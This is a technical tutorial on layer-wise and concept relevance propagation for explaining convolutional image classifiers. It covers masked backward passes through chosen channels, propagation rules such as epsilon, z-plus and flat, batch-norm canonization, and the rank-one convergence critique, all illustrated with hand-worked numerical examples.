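# Tracing a convolutional network's decision through a single neuron: conditional relevance propagation and relevance maximization

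## What an attribution map shows and how relevance propagation computes it

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. In image classification, it starts from the network's score for a class, say "dog", and divides that score among the neurons of the layer below. It continues layer by layer until each pixel of the image has a share. These shares form an attribution map, or heatmap, usually drawn in colour over the image. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) restricts the same backward pass so that only the share passing through a chosen neuron or group of neurons reaches the pixels. Relevance maximization (RelMax) uses the same kind of score to find the images in a large set for which that neuron mattered most. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022)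 introduced both techniques. Both depend on the basic LRP step, which is simple enough to carry out by hand.

### Neurons, filters and channels

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one score per class. A neural network computes these scores through a stack of layers, each computing a new array of numbers from the array below it. Each number is the output, or activation, of one neuron. A neuron multiplies the activations below it by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, usually ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

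In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share their weights. A set of shared weights is called a filter. The layer applies each filter at every position, and the neurons that hold the resulting values form a grid called the filter's channel. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier used in many of the CRP experiments, has 512 channels of 14 by 14 neurons. Studying its 512 filters is far easier than studying its roughly 100,000 neurons one by one.

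Since all neurons of a channel apply the same weights, they measure the same pattern in different places. Achtibat and colleagues build a working assumption on this: each channel stands for one concept, such as "fur" or "eye". Shared weights justify rather less than that. They guarantee that a channel measures the same thing everywhere in the image, but the thing need not be one that a person would recognise, or a single thing at all. Achtibat and colleagues adopt the assumption for simplicity, with support from earlier studies that found neurons with recognisable meanings, and they grant that sets of filters, rather than single ones, generally encode concepts. (Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things.)

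The assumption is still in use, with adjustments. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a network that reads DNA sequences and sums each filter's relevance over all positions in the sequence to get a single score per filter. It then clusters filters whose scores are strongly correlated and runs statistical tests on the clusters, narrowing down to single filters where the evidence allows.

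### What the scores mean

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to write a classifier's output f(x) as a sum with one term for each input:

f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_V

A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative score as evidence against it. A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), and the pixel's score is the sum of their three scores.

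This differs from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, whereas a decomposition concerns what makes it a car. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, make the same distinction. They treat relevance as a description of how the output is shared among the inputs, not a prediction of how the output would change if the inputs did.

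### The backward step

The forward pass supplies everything that the backward pass needs. For a neuron j and each neuron i that feeds it, write aᵢ for the activation of i and wᵢⱼ for the weight between them. The contribution of i to j, and the sum of all contributions to j, are

zᵢⱼ = aᵢ wᵢⱼ  and  zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ

Suppose that neuron j already holds relevance Rⱼ. In the basic rule, j sends each of its inputs a message in proportion to what that input contributed:

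Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Neuron i usually feeds several neurons, and its relevance is the sum of the messages from all of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The procedure starts at the output, where relevance equals the score, and repeats these two formulas down to the pixels. It is based on the idea, stated in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), that a neuron is relevant if it contributes to other relevant neurons.

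ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes back through it unchanged. A neuron whose activation ReLU sets to zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance from that layer.

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property that goes by the name of conservation. The proof takes one line:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

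Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where no current is lost at the junctions, so the currents leaving add up to the current that entered. The last equality in the proof assumes that zⱼ contains only the contributions of the inputs, but many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum. Gibaru and Nyiri treat the bias as an extra input with the constant value 1. This restores conservation, but some of the score ends up on the biases and never reaches a pixel.

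Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, giving a sum of 2, and its relevance is also 2. The basic rule sends back 3 and −1. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions' absolute values would send back 1.5 and 0.5. Both splits add up to 2, but the second gives positive relevance to an input that lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample for a linear classifier and conclude that a decomposition that conserves relevance is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy. Their proportional formula is one of these, though it must be modified where zⱼ is zero. Later work refined it into a family of propagation rules.

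The same neuron shows why relevance is a poor predictor of how much the output changes when an input is removed. Its first input has relevance 3, but setting that input to zero makes the sum −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by only 2.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take an "image" of three pixels with values x = (2, 1, 3), two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3  
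h₂ = x₂ + x₃ = 4  
output = 2·h₁ + h₂ = 10

Both hidden sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output starts with relevance 10. It receives 2·3 = 6 from h₁ and 4 from h₂. These contributions already add up to 10, so the relevances of h₁ and h₂ are 6 and 4.

Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance among its pixels. The sum of h₁ is 3, of which x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed 1, so x₁ receives 6 · 2/3 = 4 and x₂ receives 6 · 1/3 = 2. The sum of h₂ is 4, of which x₂ contributed 1 and x₃ contributed 3, so x₂ receives 1 and x₃ receives 3. Adding up the messages for each pixel gives the attribution map (4, 3, 3), which again totals 10.

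| | through h₁ | through h₂ | total for the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₃ = 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| total for the hidden neuron | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Multiplying each input by its gradient provides an independent check. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this gives the same result as the basic rule on networks made of ReLU and max-pooling (a layer type that keeps only the largest activation in each patch). In terms of its pixels, the small network computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, so its gradient is (2, 3, 1). Multiplying by the inputs (2, 1, 3) gives (4, 3, 3).

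The gradient alone would have ranked the pixels differently. In the version of sensitivity analysis that Montavon and colleagues describe, a pixel's score is its squared gradient, which gives (4, 9, 1). The middle pixel scores highest because the output is most sensitive to it. It does not score highest in the relevance map because its value in this image is only 1. The squared gradients sum to 14, which is unrelated to the output of 10.

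### What the sum hides

An attribution map contains only the right-hand column of the table. It shows a 3 for the middle pixel, but not that 2 of the 3 came through h₁ and 1 through h₂. If h₁ responded to eyes and h₂ to feathers, a reader could not tell from the map which of them had made the middle pixel important.

The lost information cannot be recovered from the map. A second network has hidden neurons 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 7 and x₃ = 3, and its output is their sum. It computes the same function and has the same map (4, 3, 3), but the middle pixel's 3 comes entirely through the first hidden neuron. Where the basic rule equals input times gradient, any two networks that compute the same function around a given image have the same map for it, whatever their internal structure.

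*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loss. Its smallest unit is a walk, a route from one pixel to the output that passes through one neuron in each layer. Four walks in the small network carry relevance. Scaled to sum to 1, as the paper requires, their relevances are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The relevance of any neuron or pixel is the sum of the relevances of all walks through it, just as a marginal probability is a sum of joint probabilities. A heatmap contains only the marginals for the pixels, and in general many different joint distributions have the same marginals.

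Worse, contributions can cancel. If we add a second class to the small network, with the output h₂ − h₁ = 1, its hidden relevances are −3 for h₁ and 4 for h₂, and the pixel map is (−2, 0, 3). The middle pixel contributes 1 in favour of the class through h₂ and 1 against it through h₁, so its score is 0 and it looks irrelevant.

In real classifiers, the problem is clearest when the classes resemble each other. Achtibat and colleagues show heatmaps from a classifier of bird species, and for species after species the map marks the bird's head. The maps don't show whether the eye or the beak mattered, or what about it did. The map for a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, highlights the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but the network could have relied on the colour of these parts, their shape, or both. These are a few selected images, so they show that the problem occurs but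 not how often. The heatmaps would also look alike whether the network used different channels for different species, all of them active at the head, or much the same channels each time.

Adding up the channels' relevance also obscures how much each channel contributes. In another of their examples, a picture of a dog, the channel for fur contributes more to the class "dog" than the channel for eyes. But fur covers much of the animal, so its relevance is spread over many pixels, while the channels for eyes and snout both concentrate theirs in a small area around the eye. That area is the brightest part of the heatmap, so someone judging by brightness would wrongly rank eyes above fur.

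### From masking outputs to masking hidden neurons

A heatmap for a particular class already comes from a masked backward pass. To explain one output of a classifier with a thousand outputs, one per class, LRP sets the starting relevance of that output to its score and that of all the others to zero.

Without this mask, the map would mix evidence about different classes. Starting from both outputs of the small network at once gives (4, 3, 3) + (−2, 0, 3) = (2, 3, 6). The first pixel's 2 combines evidence for the first class (4) with evidence against the second (−2), so its sign no longer has a clear meaning. Achtibat and colleagues show the same effect on handwritten digits, where the map computed from all ten outputs together is the sum of the ten separate maps. This happens because, once the activations are fixed, the backward step is linear in the relevances Rⱼ that enter it, so relevance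 arriving from several neurons adds up.

CRP relies on the same linearity holding at every layer. The heatmap for one class is a sum of maps, one for each neuron in a given hidden layer, just as the map for all digits was a sum over outputs. The map for all digits doesn't explain the digit 7 because it mixes the classes, and the heatmap for one class mixes the contributions of hidden neurons in the same way. We can separate these contributions as we separated the classes, by multiplying the relevance of the neurons we want by one and the rest by zero.

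However, masking the output to a single class does not always produce a map of what is special to that class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) evaluated LRP and found that its maps did not discriminate between classes. The contrastive form of LRP it proposed did better in the comparisons, but explanations for similar classes remained similar. How much a map depends on the class varies with the propagation rule, and this is one of the properties Gibaru and Nyiri use to distinguish the rules in their tests on VGG-16.

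### Where the idea came from

Bach and colleagues published LRP in 2015 for both neural networks and an older type of image classifier built on "bags" of local features. Montavon and colleagues credit an earlier version of the propagation approach to Landecker and colleagues, who had used it on hierarchical networks.

The step to hidden neurons appears in a few lines of practical advice in the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues. They note that a method that propagates a quantity back through the network can keep only the part that flows through a chosen neuron or feature map (channel). This separates components of the explanation that would otherwise be mixed together in the heatmap. Of the five explanation techniques they compare, only relevance propagation allows both this filtering and pooling (adding up scores over a region of the image). The tutorial does not develop filtering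 further.

The idea lay unused for some years. Every LRP pass computes relevances for all hidden neurons on its way to the pixels, but most users discarded them because, according to Achtibat and colleagues, the features inside a trained network are usually undecipherable. Learning that channel 274 of some layer received a large part of the score for "dog" is of little use to someone who does not know what channel 274 responds to. The group's 2022 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, therefore develops the filter together with a way of giving the channels a meaning. The masked backward pass shows where in the image a channel's share of the score comes from. The images on which the channel receives the most relevance help a person decide what it stands for. For channel 274 of a late VGG-16 layer, these images show fur.

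## Restricting the backward pass to one neuron or channel

To mask hidden neurons, Achtibat and colleagues add one factor to the basic LRP message from neuron j to its input i:

Rᵢ←ⱼ(x | θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · [ Σ δ(j, c) ] · Rⱼ(x | θ), where the sum runs over all c in θₗ

Here x is the image, θₗ is the user's selection of neurons in layer l, and θ holds the selections already made in the layers above, including the class. The Kronecker delta δ(j, c) equals 1 when j and c are the same neuron and 0 otherwise. Since j can match at most one selected neuron, the sum is 1 if j is selected and 0 if it isn't. In code, the bracket is an array of ones and zeros that multiplies the layer's relevance. In a layer where the user selects nothing, all neurons pass their relevance on.

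A neuron in a convolutional layer has three coordinates: its position (p, q) in the grid and its channel j. The mask looks only at the channel:

Rᵢ←₍p,q,j₎(x | θ ∪ θₗ) = (zᵢ₍p,q,j₎ / z₍p,q,j₎) · [ Σ δ(j, c) ] · R₍p,q,j₎(x | θ)

All positions of the chosen channel therefore keep their relevance. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, choosing one channel leaves at most 196 neurons with relevance to propagate to the layer below.

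The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store every activation.
2. Choose an output. Set its starting relevance to its score and that of all other outputs to zero.
3. Propagate relevance down to the layer that contains the chosen channel.
4. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
5. Propagate what remains to the pixels.

The first three steps are the same for every channel of the layer, so a program can store their result and repeat only the last two. Achtibat and colleagues usually rank the channels by their relevance after step 3 and compute maps for the highest-ranked ones.

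Step 2 allows different choices of starting relevance. An object detector returns many bounding boxes, each with its own class scores. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) start from the class score of a single box, so they explain one object at a time. For a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, they set the starting relevance to 1 at each output pixel assigned to the class being explained. The later steps don't change.

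The mask acts only on the backward pass. All activations come from the intact network, so a conditional map shows the relevance that passed through a channel with the other channels present, which is not the same as the heatmap of a network with those channels removed.

### The small network again

In the small network, the pixels (2, 1, 3) give h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3, h₂ = x₂ + x₃ = 4 and an output of 2·h₁ + h₂ = 10. After step 3, the relevances of h₁ and h₂ are 6 and 4. Setting the relevance of h₂ to zero gives the map (4, 2, 0), and setting that of h₁ to zero instead gives (0, 1, 3). The two maps add up to the ordinary heatmap, (4, 3, 3).

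The benefit is clearer for the second class, h₂ − h₁. In its heatmap, (−2, 0, 3), the middle pixel is 0 because contributions of −1 and 1 cancel. The conditional maps, (−2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), show these contributions separately.

Conditional maps can also distinguish networks with the same heatmap. For this image, the alternative network with hidden neurons 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x₃ had the same heatmap, (4, 3, 3), but its conditional maps are (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

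### Why selections combine as OR and AND

If we select the channels for fur and eyes in the same layer, we keep every path from a pixel to the output that crosses the layer at a neuron of either channel, which is a logical OR. If we select the class "dog" at the output and the fur channel in a lower layer, we keep only the paths that pass through both, which is a logical AND. Achtibat and colleagues write this condition as "dog ∧ fur". An AND between two channels of the same layer would keep no paths, since no path crosses a layer twice.

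Xiong and colleagues turn this into rules that resemble those of probability. For two sets of neurons A and B in one layer,

R(A ∪ B) = R(A) + R(B) − R(A ∩ B)

Two different channels share no neurons, so their relevances add. Unlike probability, relevance can be negative, so adding a channel to a selection can make the total smaller. For the second class, h₂ alone has relevance 4, while "h₁ or h₂" has relevance −3 + 4 = 1.

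An AND across layers is a stronger claim, since it credits two neurons with a contribution they made together. Xiong and colleagues test it by removing neurons. For sets A and B in different layers they define the joint contribution as

f(x) − f(x without A) − f(x without B) + f(x without both)

We can try this on h₁ and the middle pixel. The output is 10. It falls to 4 without h₁, to 7 without the pixel and to 3 without both, so the joint contribution is 10 − 4 − 7 + 3 = 2. The relevance that reaches the middle pixel through h₁ is also 2. The two values match exactly here because no removal pushes a sum below zero, where ReLU would set it to zero.

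In trained networks, joint relevance matches joint contribution less closely. The correlation between them was 0.95 for pairs of neurons in a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, 0.45 for triples in that network, and 0.53 for combinations of channels in VGG-16. Adding the separate relevances instead gave correlations of 0.46, 0.01 and 0.0005, respectively. Joint relevance therefore helps identify which neurons work together, although for a network the size of VGG-16 I would treat a single score as a rough estimate.

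### When the maps add up, and to what

The conditional maps of all channels in a layer add up to the full heatmap, provided that the backward step is linear in the incoming relevance, as it is in LRP, and that every path through the network crosses the layer. The second condition fails in networks where shortcut connections let some paths bypass the layer.

Whether the numbers also add up to the class score depends on conservation. With a conserving rule, the sum of a conditional map equals the relevance that the channel held at the mask:

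R(x | θ) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

For h₁ the sum is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, so h₁ accounts for 6 of the 10 points of the score. We can sum over the pixels or over any layer below the mask. Summing separately for each channel of a lower layer shows which channels feed the chosen one. Achtibat and colleagues draw graphs from these sums.

A bias breaks the equality. If h₁ also adds a constant 1, then h₁ = 4 and the output is 12. The relevance of h₁ is 8, of which the pixels receive 4 and 2 and the bias the remaining 2. The conditional maps still add up to the full heatmap, but the map through h₁ sums to 6 although h₁ contributed 8. It is therefore safer to rank channels by their total relevance at the layer itself, before biases absorb any of it.

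The effect of a leak depends on the propagation rule. Xiong and colleagues point out that some rules scale the relevance of every neuron in a layer by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking of channels. Under other rules, the factor varies between neurons, so summing relevance over pixels can rank two channels in the wrong order.

### Starting from the class or from the channel

So far the backward pass has started at a class output, producing a class-seeded map. It can also start at the channel. Achtibat and colleagues set the relevance of the chosen channel's neurons to their own activations, set all other relevance in the layer to zero, and propagate to the pixels. For h₁, whose activation is 3, this gives the map (2, 1, 0). The map sums to 3, so it divides up the activation of h₁ as a heatmap divides up a class score. Nothing in the layers above h₁ affects the map.

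The three maps through h₁ are closely related:

| start | relevance at h₁ | map |
|---|---|---|
| activation of h₁ | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| first class | 6 | (4, 2, 0) |
| second class | −3 | (−2, −1, 0) |

Each is a multiple of the others, and this holds for any single neuron. Below the neuron, the backward pass multiplies whatever relevance arrives by fractions that the forward pass has already fixed. Writing R_h for the relevance that a class sends to neuron h, and a_h for the neuron's activation, we get

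class-seeded map = (R_h / a_h) · activation-seeded map

Changing the class can strengthen the map, weaken it, reverse its sign or erase it, but cannot move relevance from one pixel to another. For a neuron in a fully connected layer, the maps for ten classes are therefore the same map multiplied by different numbers.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) expands CRP as "Conditional Relevance Propagation", and the result is now commonly called a "conditional map". These names can mislead, because in the terms of Xiong and colleagues, CRP computes the joint relevance of the pixel, the neuron and the class. Dividing by the neuron's total gives the conditional relevance in their sense, which for h₁ is (2/3, 1/3, 0) in every row of the table. They express the same fact in terms of probability by assuming that once we know which neuron a path crosses, the layers above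 don't further affect how its relevance spreads below.

A channel behaves differently because it consists of many neurons, and each has its own multiplier. In the small network, both hidden neurons add two neighbouring pixels with weights of 1, so we can regard them as a single filter applied at two positions. Starting from both activations gives the channel's activation-seeded map, (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). For the first class, the multipliers at the two positions are 2 and 1, which gives (4, 3, 3). For the second class, they are −1 and 1, which gives (−2, 0, 3). None of these maps is a multiple of another. The third pixel is brightest in the activation-seeded map, but the first is brightest in the map for the first class.

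A channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 196 such multipliers, one for each position. The class determines the size and sign of each multiplier but does not change the pattern of pixels behind each position. Positions where the channel is inactive contribute nothing for any class.

An activation-seeded map therefore shows which pixels made a channel respond, while a class-seeded map shows where that response counted for or against a particular class. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, a 2026 study of DNA sequences, draws the same distinction between its two kinds of map.

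It is often worth computing both the class-seeded and activation-seeded maps. A faint class-seeded map can mean either that the channel did not detect its pattern in the image, or that it did but the network did not use it for this class. The activation-seeded map distinguishes these cases. The second case can occur in crowded scenes. For a detector that finds a horse with a rider, Dreyer and colleagues note that the most active channels may correspond to the rider, or to something that plays no part in any detection.

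### Comparison with enlarged activation maps

Enlarging a channel's grid of activations to the size of the image is another way to locate its response, and it takes less computation. Network Dissection, an earlier method for naming what filters detect, does this. The approach is reasonable because convolution is local, so an activation's position in the grid usually corresponds to the part of the image that caused it. It needs only a forward pass and no choice of propagation rule.

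The enlarged grid is imprecise. VGG-16 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of a 14 by 14 grid stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and enlarging the grid blurs it further. Each cell's neuron also responds to a region larger than its block. In the small network, the 3 of h₁ would spread over its two pixels without showing that one contributed twice as much as the other. The activation-seeded map (2, 1, 0) shows this difference, and it is also available for fully connected layers, where a neuron has a single value and no grid to enlarge.

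Enlarged activations, like activation-seeded maps, do not depend on the class. An experiment in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an idea of how much this matters. They scored an image classifier's filters in several ways on 100 photographs and, for each image, switched off the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. The correlation between a filter's activation and the resulting drop in the class score was only 0.07, so activation was a very poor guide to how much the network relied on a filter.

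### Comparison with gradients through one unit

Gradients can be routed through a single neuron as well. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is a sum over the neurons of any layer that every path crosses. Keeping the term for one neuron h and multiplying by the pixel value gives

xᵢ · (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ)

For h₁, the first derivative is 2 and the second is (1, 1, 0), so the result is (4, 2, 0), the same as the CRP map. They match because the basic LRP rule equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, so CRP with that rule is gradient times input through the chosen units.

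The two differ when LRP uses other rules. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and small changes to an image can alter them sharply. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes LRP as smoothing the gradient within a single backward pass, and interprets one of its rules as a gradient biased towards positive values. LRP's practical advantage over plain gradients therefore comes from the choice of rule, not from the mask.

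Dhamdhere and colleagues go further and object to gradients taken at a single point. In their example, a neuron y = 2x feeds the output min(y, 1), which stops growing once y reaches 1. (The paper prints "max", but its numbers fit "min".) At x = 1, y is 2 and the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and y gets no credit, although it is the only route from input to output. The basic LRP rule has the same problem if we build the output from a ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − y), because the ReLU is inactive at this point and passes no relevance down to y.

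Their remedy, conductance, starts from a baseline x′ such as a black image and moves in a straight line to the actual image, collecting the gradient through the neuron along the way:

Condᵢ(h) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The derivatives are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). In the example, y now receives the full 1 because the output still grows along the first half of the line. For h₁ in the small network, the gradient is constant along the line from a black image, so conductance again gives (4, 2, 0).

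The experiments do not settle which measure is better. In the test that switched off filters, gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop in score, compared with 0.79 for conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test favours the gradient because removing filters one by one resembles taking a gradient. They limited the test to 100 images because conductance took so much computation. In a second test, they trained simple classifiers to tell five classes apart using only the five filters that each measure ranked highest. Conductance reached 69% accuracy, gradient times activation 57% and plain activation 47%. Neither test included LRP.

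### What belongs to LRP and what does not

Conductance has most of the features of CRP described in this section. It yields a map for each neuron, the map sums to the neuron's total, and a layer's totals sum to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Dreyer and colleagues accordingly present CRP as an extension of attribution methods based on the gradient or a modified gradient, and they choose LRP from among these methods.

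Any method that sends a signal backwards layer by layer can use the mask, the two starting points, and the OR and AND of paths, but not every such method is additive. Sensitivity analysis is not, because it squares the gradient. The gradients through h₁ and h₂ are (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), whose squares add up to (4, 5, 1), while the square of the full gradient is (4, 9, 1). Guided backpropagation is not additive either, because it deletes negative signals at every ReLU. If one channel sends 2 to a neuron and another sends −3, the full pass deletes the total of −1, but a pass masked to the first channel keeps the 2. This fits the comparison by Montavon and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation allows filtering but not pooling.

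Methods that perturb the input, such as covering parts of the image and recording the change in the output, have no backward pass to mask. Xiong and colleagues suggest defining the relevance of a path by perturbing hidden neurons instead, or by higher-order derivatives, but do not test either idea.

LRP itself supplies the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ and the rules that modify them. These let LRP divide up a score in one backward pass without a baseline image. They also determine what a conditional map looks like, since the same mask on the same channel can give a clean map under one rule and a noisy one under another.

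## Choosing the propagation rules and the layer

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance by zⱼ, the sum of its inputs' contributions, and this sum can be close to zero even when the contributions are large. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with relevance 2. The sum is 0.1, so the basic rule sends back 60 and −58. These messages still add up to 2, but each is far larger in magnitude than the neuron's relevance.

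In a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, the ratio Rⱼ / zⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to neuron j. The neuron in the example can have relevance 2 and a sum of 0.1 only if this gradient is 20. Large messages of opposite sign therefore reflect large gradients, which are common in deep networks. Binder, Weber and colleagues note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. This noise carries over to maps computed with the basic rule, including conditional maps.

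### Epsilon, z-plus and flat

Achtibat and colleagues use three other rules. The epsilon rule adds a small positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here sign(0) counts as 1, so the denominator is never zero. The rule shrinks the messages from neurons whose sums are small compared with ε and hardly affects the others. It absorbs a little relevance at each neuron, so conservation holds only approximately.

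The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions. Writing zᵢⱼ⁺ for the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, we have

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

The flat rule ignores weights and activations altogether and gives each of the neuron's nⱼ inputs the same amount:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ / nⱼ

The table shows the rules applied to two neurons, each with relevance 2. It uses an unrealistically large ε of 0.5 to make its effect visible.

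| rule | inputs contribute 3 and −1 | inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| basic | 3 and −1 | 60 and −58 |
| epsilon (ε = 0.5) | 2.4 and −0.8 | 10 and −9.7 |
| z-plus | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| flat | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The epsilon rule marks the negative input as evidence against the neuron's response, while z-plus assigns it no relevance. Z-plus also gives the same result for both neurons, even though the negative input almost switched the second one off. A z-plus map therefore shows only the inputs that excited a neuron.

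One intermediate choice is the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive part by α and the negative part by β, with α − β = 1. For the first neuron, α = 2 and β = 1 give 4 and −2. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule. Another is the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions by an adjustable amount and which Binder and colleagues use in some of their experiments.

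### The composite and what it does to signs

Most users of LRP combine several rules in one network. The CRP paper uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers at the top, the flat rule in the first convolutional layer and the z-plus rule in the other convolutional layers. Achtibat and colleagues call this combination an established best practice.

The epsilon rule suits VGG-16's fully connected layers because there are only three of them, so little gradient noise builds up, and because they combine evidence for and against a class. In the small network, the second class's output is h₂ − h₁, and epsilon with a tiny ε gives h₁ a relevance of −3 and h₂ a relevance of 4. Z-plus would give them 0 and 1, so the conditional map through h₁ would be empty. Z-plus suits the long stack of convolutional layers, where noise does the most damage.

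The first layer needs separate treatment because its inputs are pixel values. Programs usually subtract an average colour from these first, so a pixel of exactly that colour becomes 0, and any rule based on contributions gives it no relevance. The flat rule removes this dependence on the normalization and smooths the map. The price is some sharpness: a filter of 3 by 3 pixels spreads its relevance evenly over all nine. (The flat rule is also useful for finding the part of an image that a neuron can respond to, and so for cropping reference images.)

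The backward step remains linear under all three rules, so conditional maps still add up. Within the composite, z-plus and flat preserve the sign of the relevance they pass back, so negative values in a VGG-16 map must originate in the fully connected layers. A blue area in a channel's map therefore means that the channel's response there counted against the class, not that those pixels inhibited the channel. A map seeded with a convolutional channel's activations has no negative values, because those activations are positive or zero.

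### Merging batch normalization

LRP depends on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes. This causes trouble with batch normalization, a layer type that rescales each channel. Once training is over, it subtracts a fixed mean μ from the channel's values, divides by a fixed spread σ, multiplies by a learned scale s and adds a learned shift t:

y = s · (z − μ) / σ + t

This is a linear function of z, which is itself a weighted sum plus a bias b. A convolution with new weights and a new bias can therefore do the work of both layers:

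w′ = (s/σ) · w  and  b′ = (s/σ) · (b − μ) + t

Rewriting a network in this way, without changing what it computes, is called canonization. It matters most when the learned scale is negative. Suppose the neuron with contributions 3 and −1 is followed by a normalization that subtracts 5 and multiplies by −1. The neuron's sum of 2 becomes −(2 − 5) = 3. After merging, the contributions are −3 and 1 and the bias is 5, so the second input raised the result, and z-plus gives it all the relevance. Passing relevance unchanged through the normalization and applying z-plus to the original convolution would instead give all the relevance to the first input, which lowered the result.

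Achtibat and colleagues canonize their models before computing any scores, and report that earlier work found significantly better explanations after merging.

### The rank-one objection

The most serious theoretical criticism of the composite concerns the z-plus rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that repeated z-plus steps gradually erase the information from the layers above.

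One backward step through a layer is a multiplication by a matrix. Column j of this matrix lists the fractions in which neuron j divides its relevance among its inputs. Under z-plus, no fraction is negative and each column sums to 1. A pass through n layers multiplies the relevance vector at the top by the product of n such matrices:

r₀ = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ rₙ

An example network has two neurons, A and B, in every layer. At each step, A sends 70% of its relevance to the A in the layer below and 30% to the B, while B sends 40% to the A and 60% to the B.

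| layers passed | relevance starting at A | relevance starting at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 52% and 48% |
| 4 | 57.5% and 42.5% | 56.7% and 43.3% |

After four layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started. Each step averages the columns with positive weights, so they move closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove the general result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. The map at the bottom is then a multiple of c whatever relevance enters at the top, so the upper layers can change its strength or sign but not its pattern.

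Negative fractions prevent this convergence. Suppose that at each layer A sends 1.5 and −0.5 of its relevance to the neurons below, and B sends −0.5 and 1.5. After four layers, a relevance of 1 starting at A becomes 8.5 and −7.5, while the same relevance starting at B becomes −7.5 and 8.5. The two results are further apart, but their values are also much larger in magnitude than the relevance that entered. Cancellation between large positive and negative terms keeps maps distinct but also makes them noisy. In the experiments, the alpha-beta rule stopped converging only for large α and β, and its maps were then rather noisy.

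A real network has finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. To measure it, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance in a high layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and computed the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They used 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Every modified rule they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. The basic rule did not converge either. For z-plus, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

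The z-plus rule gave practically identical maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" when applied to VGG-16 on the same image.

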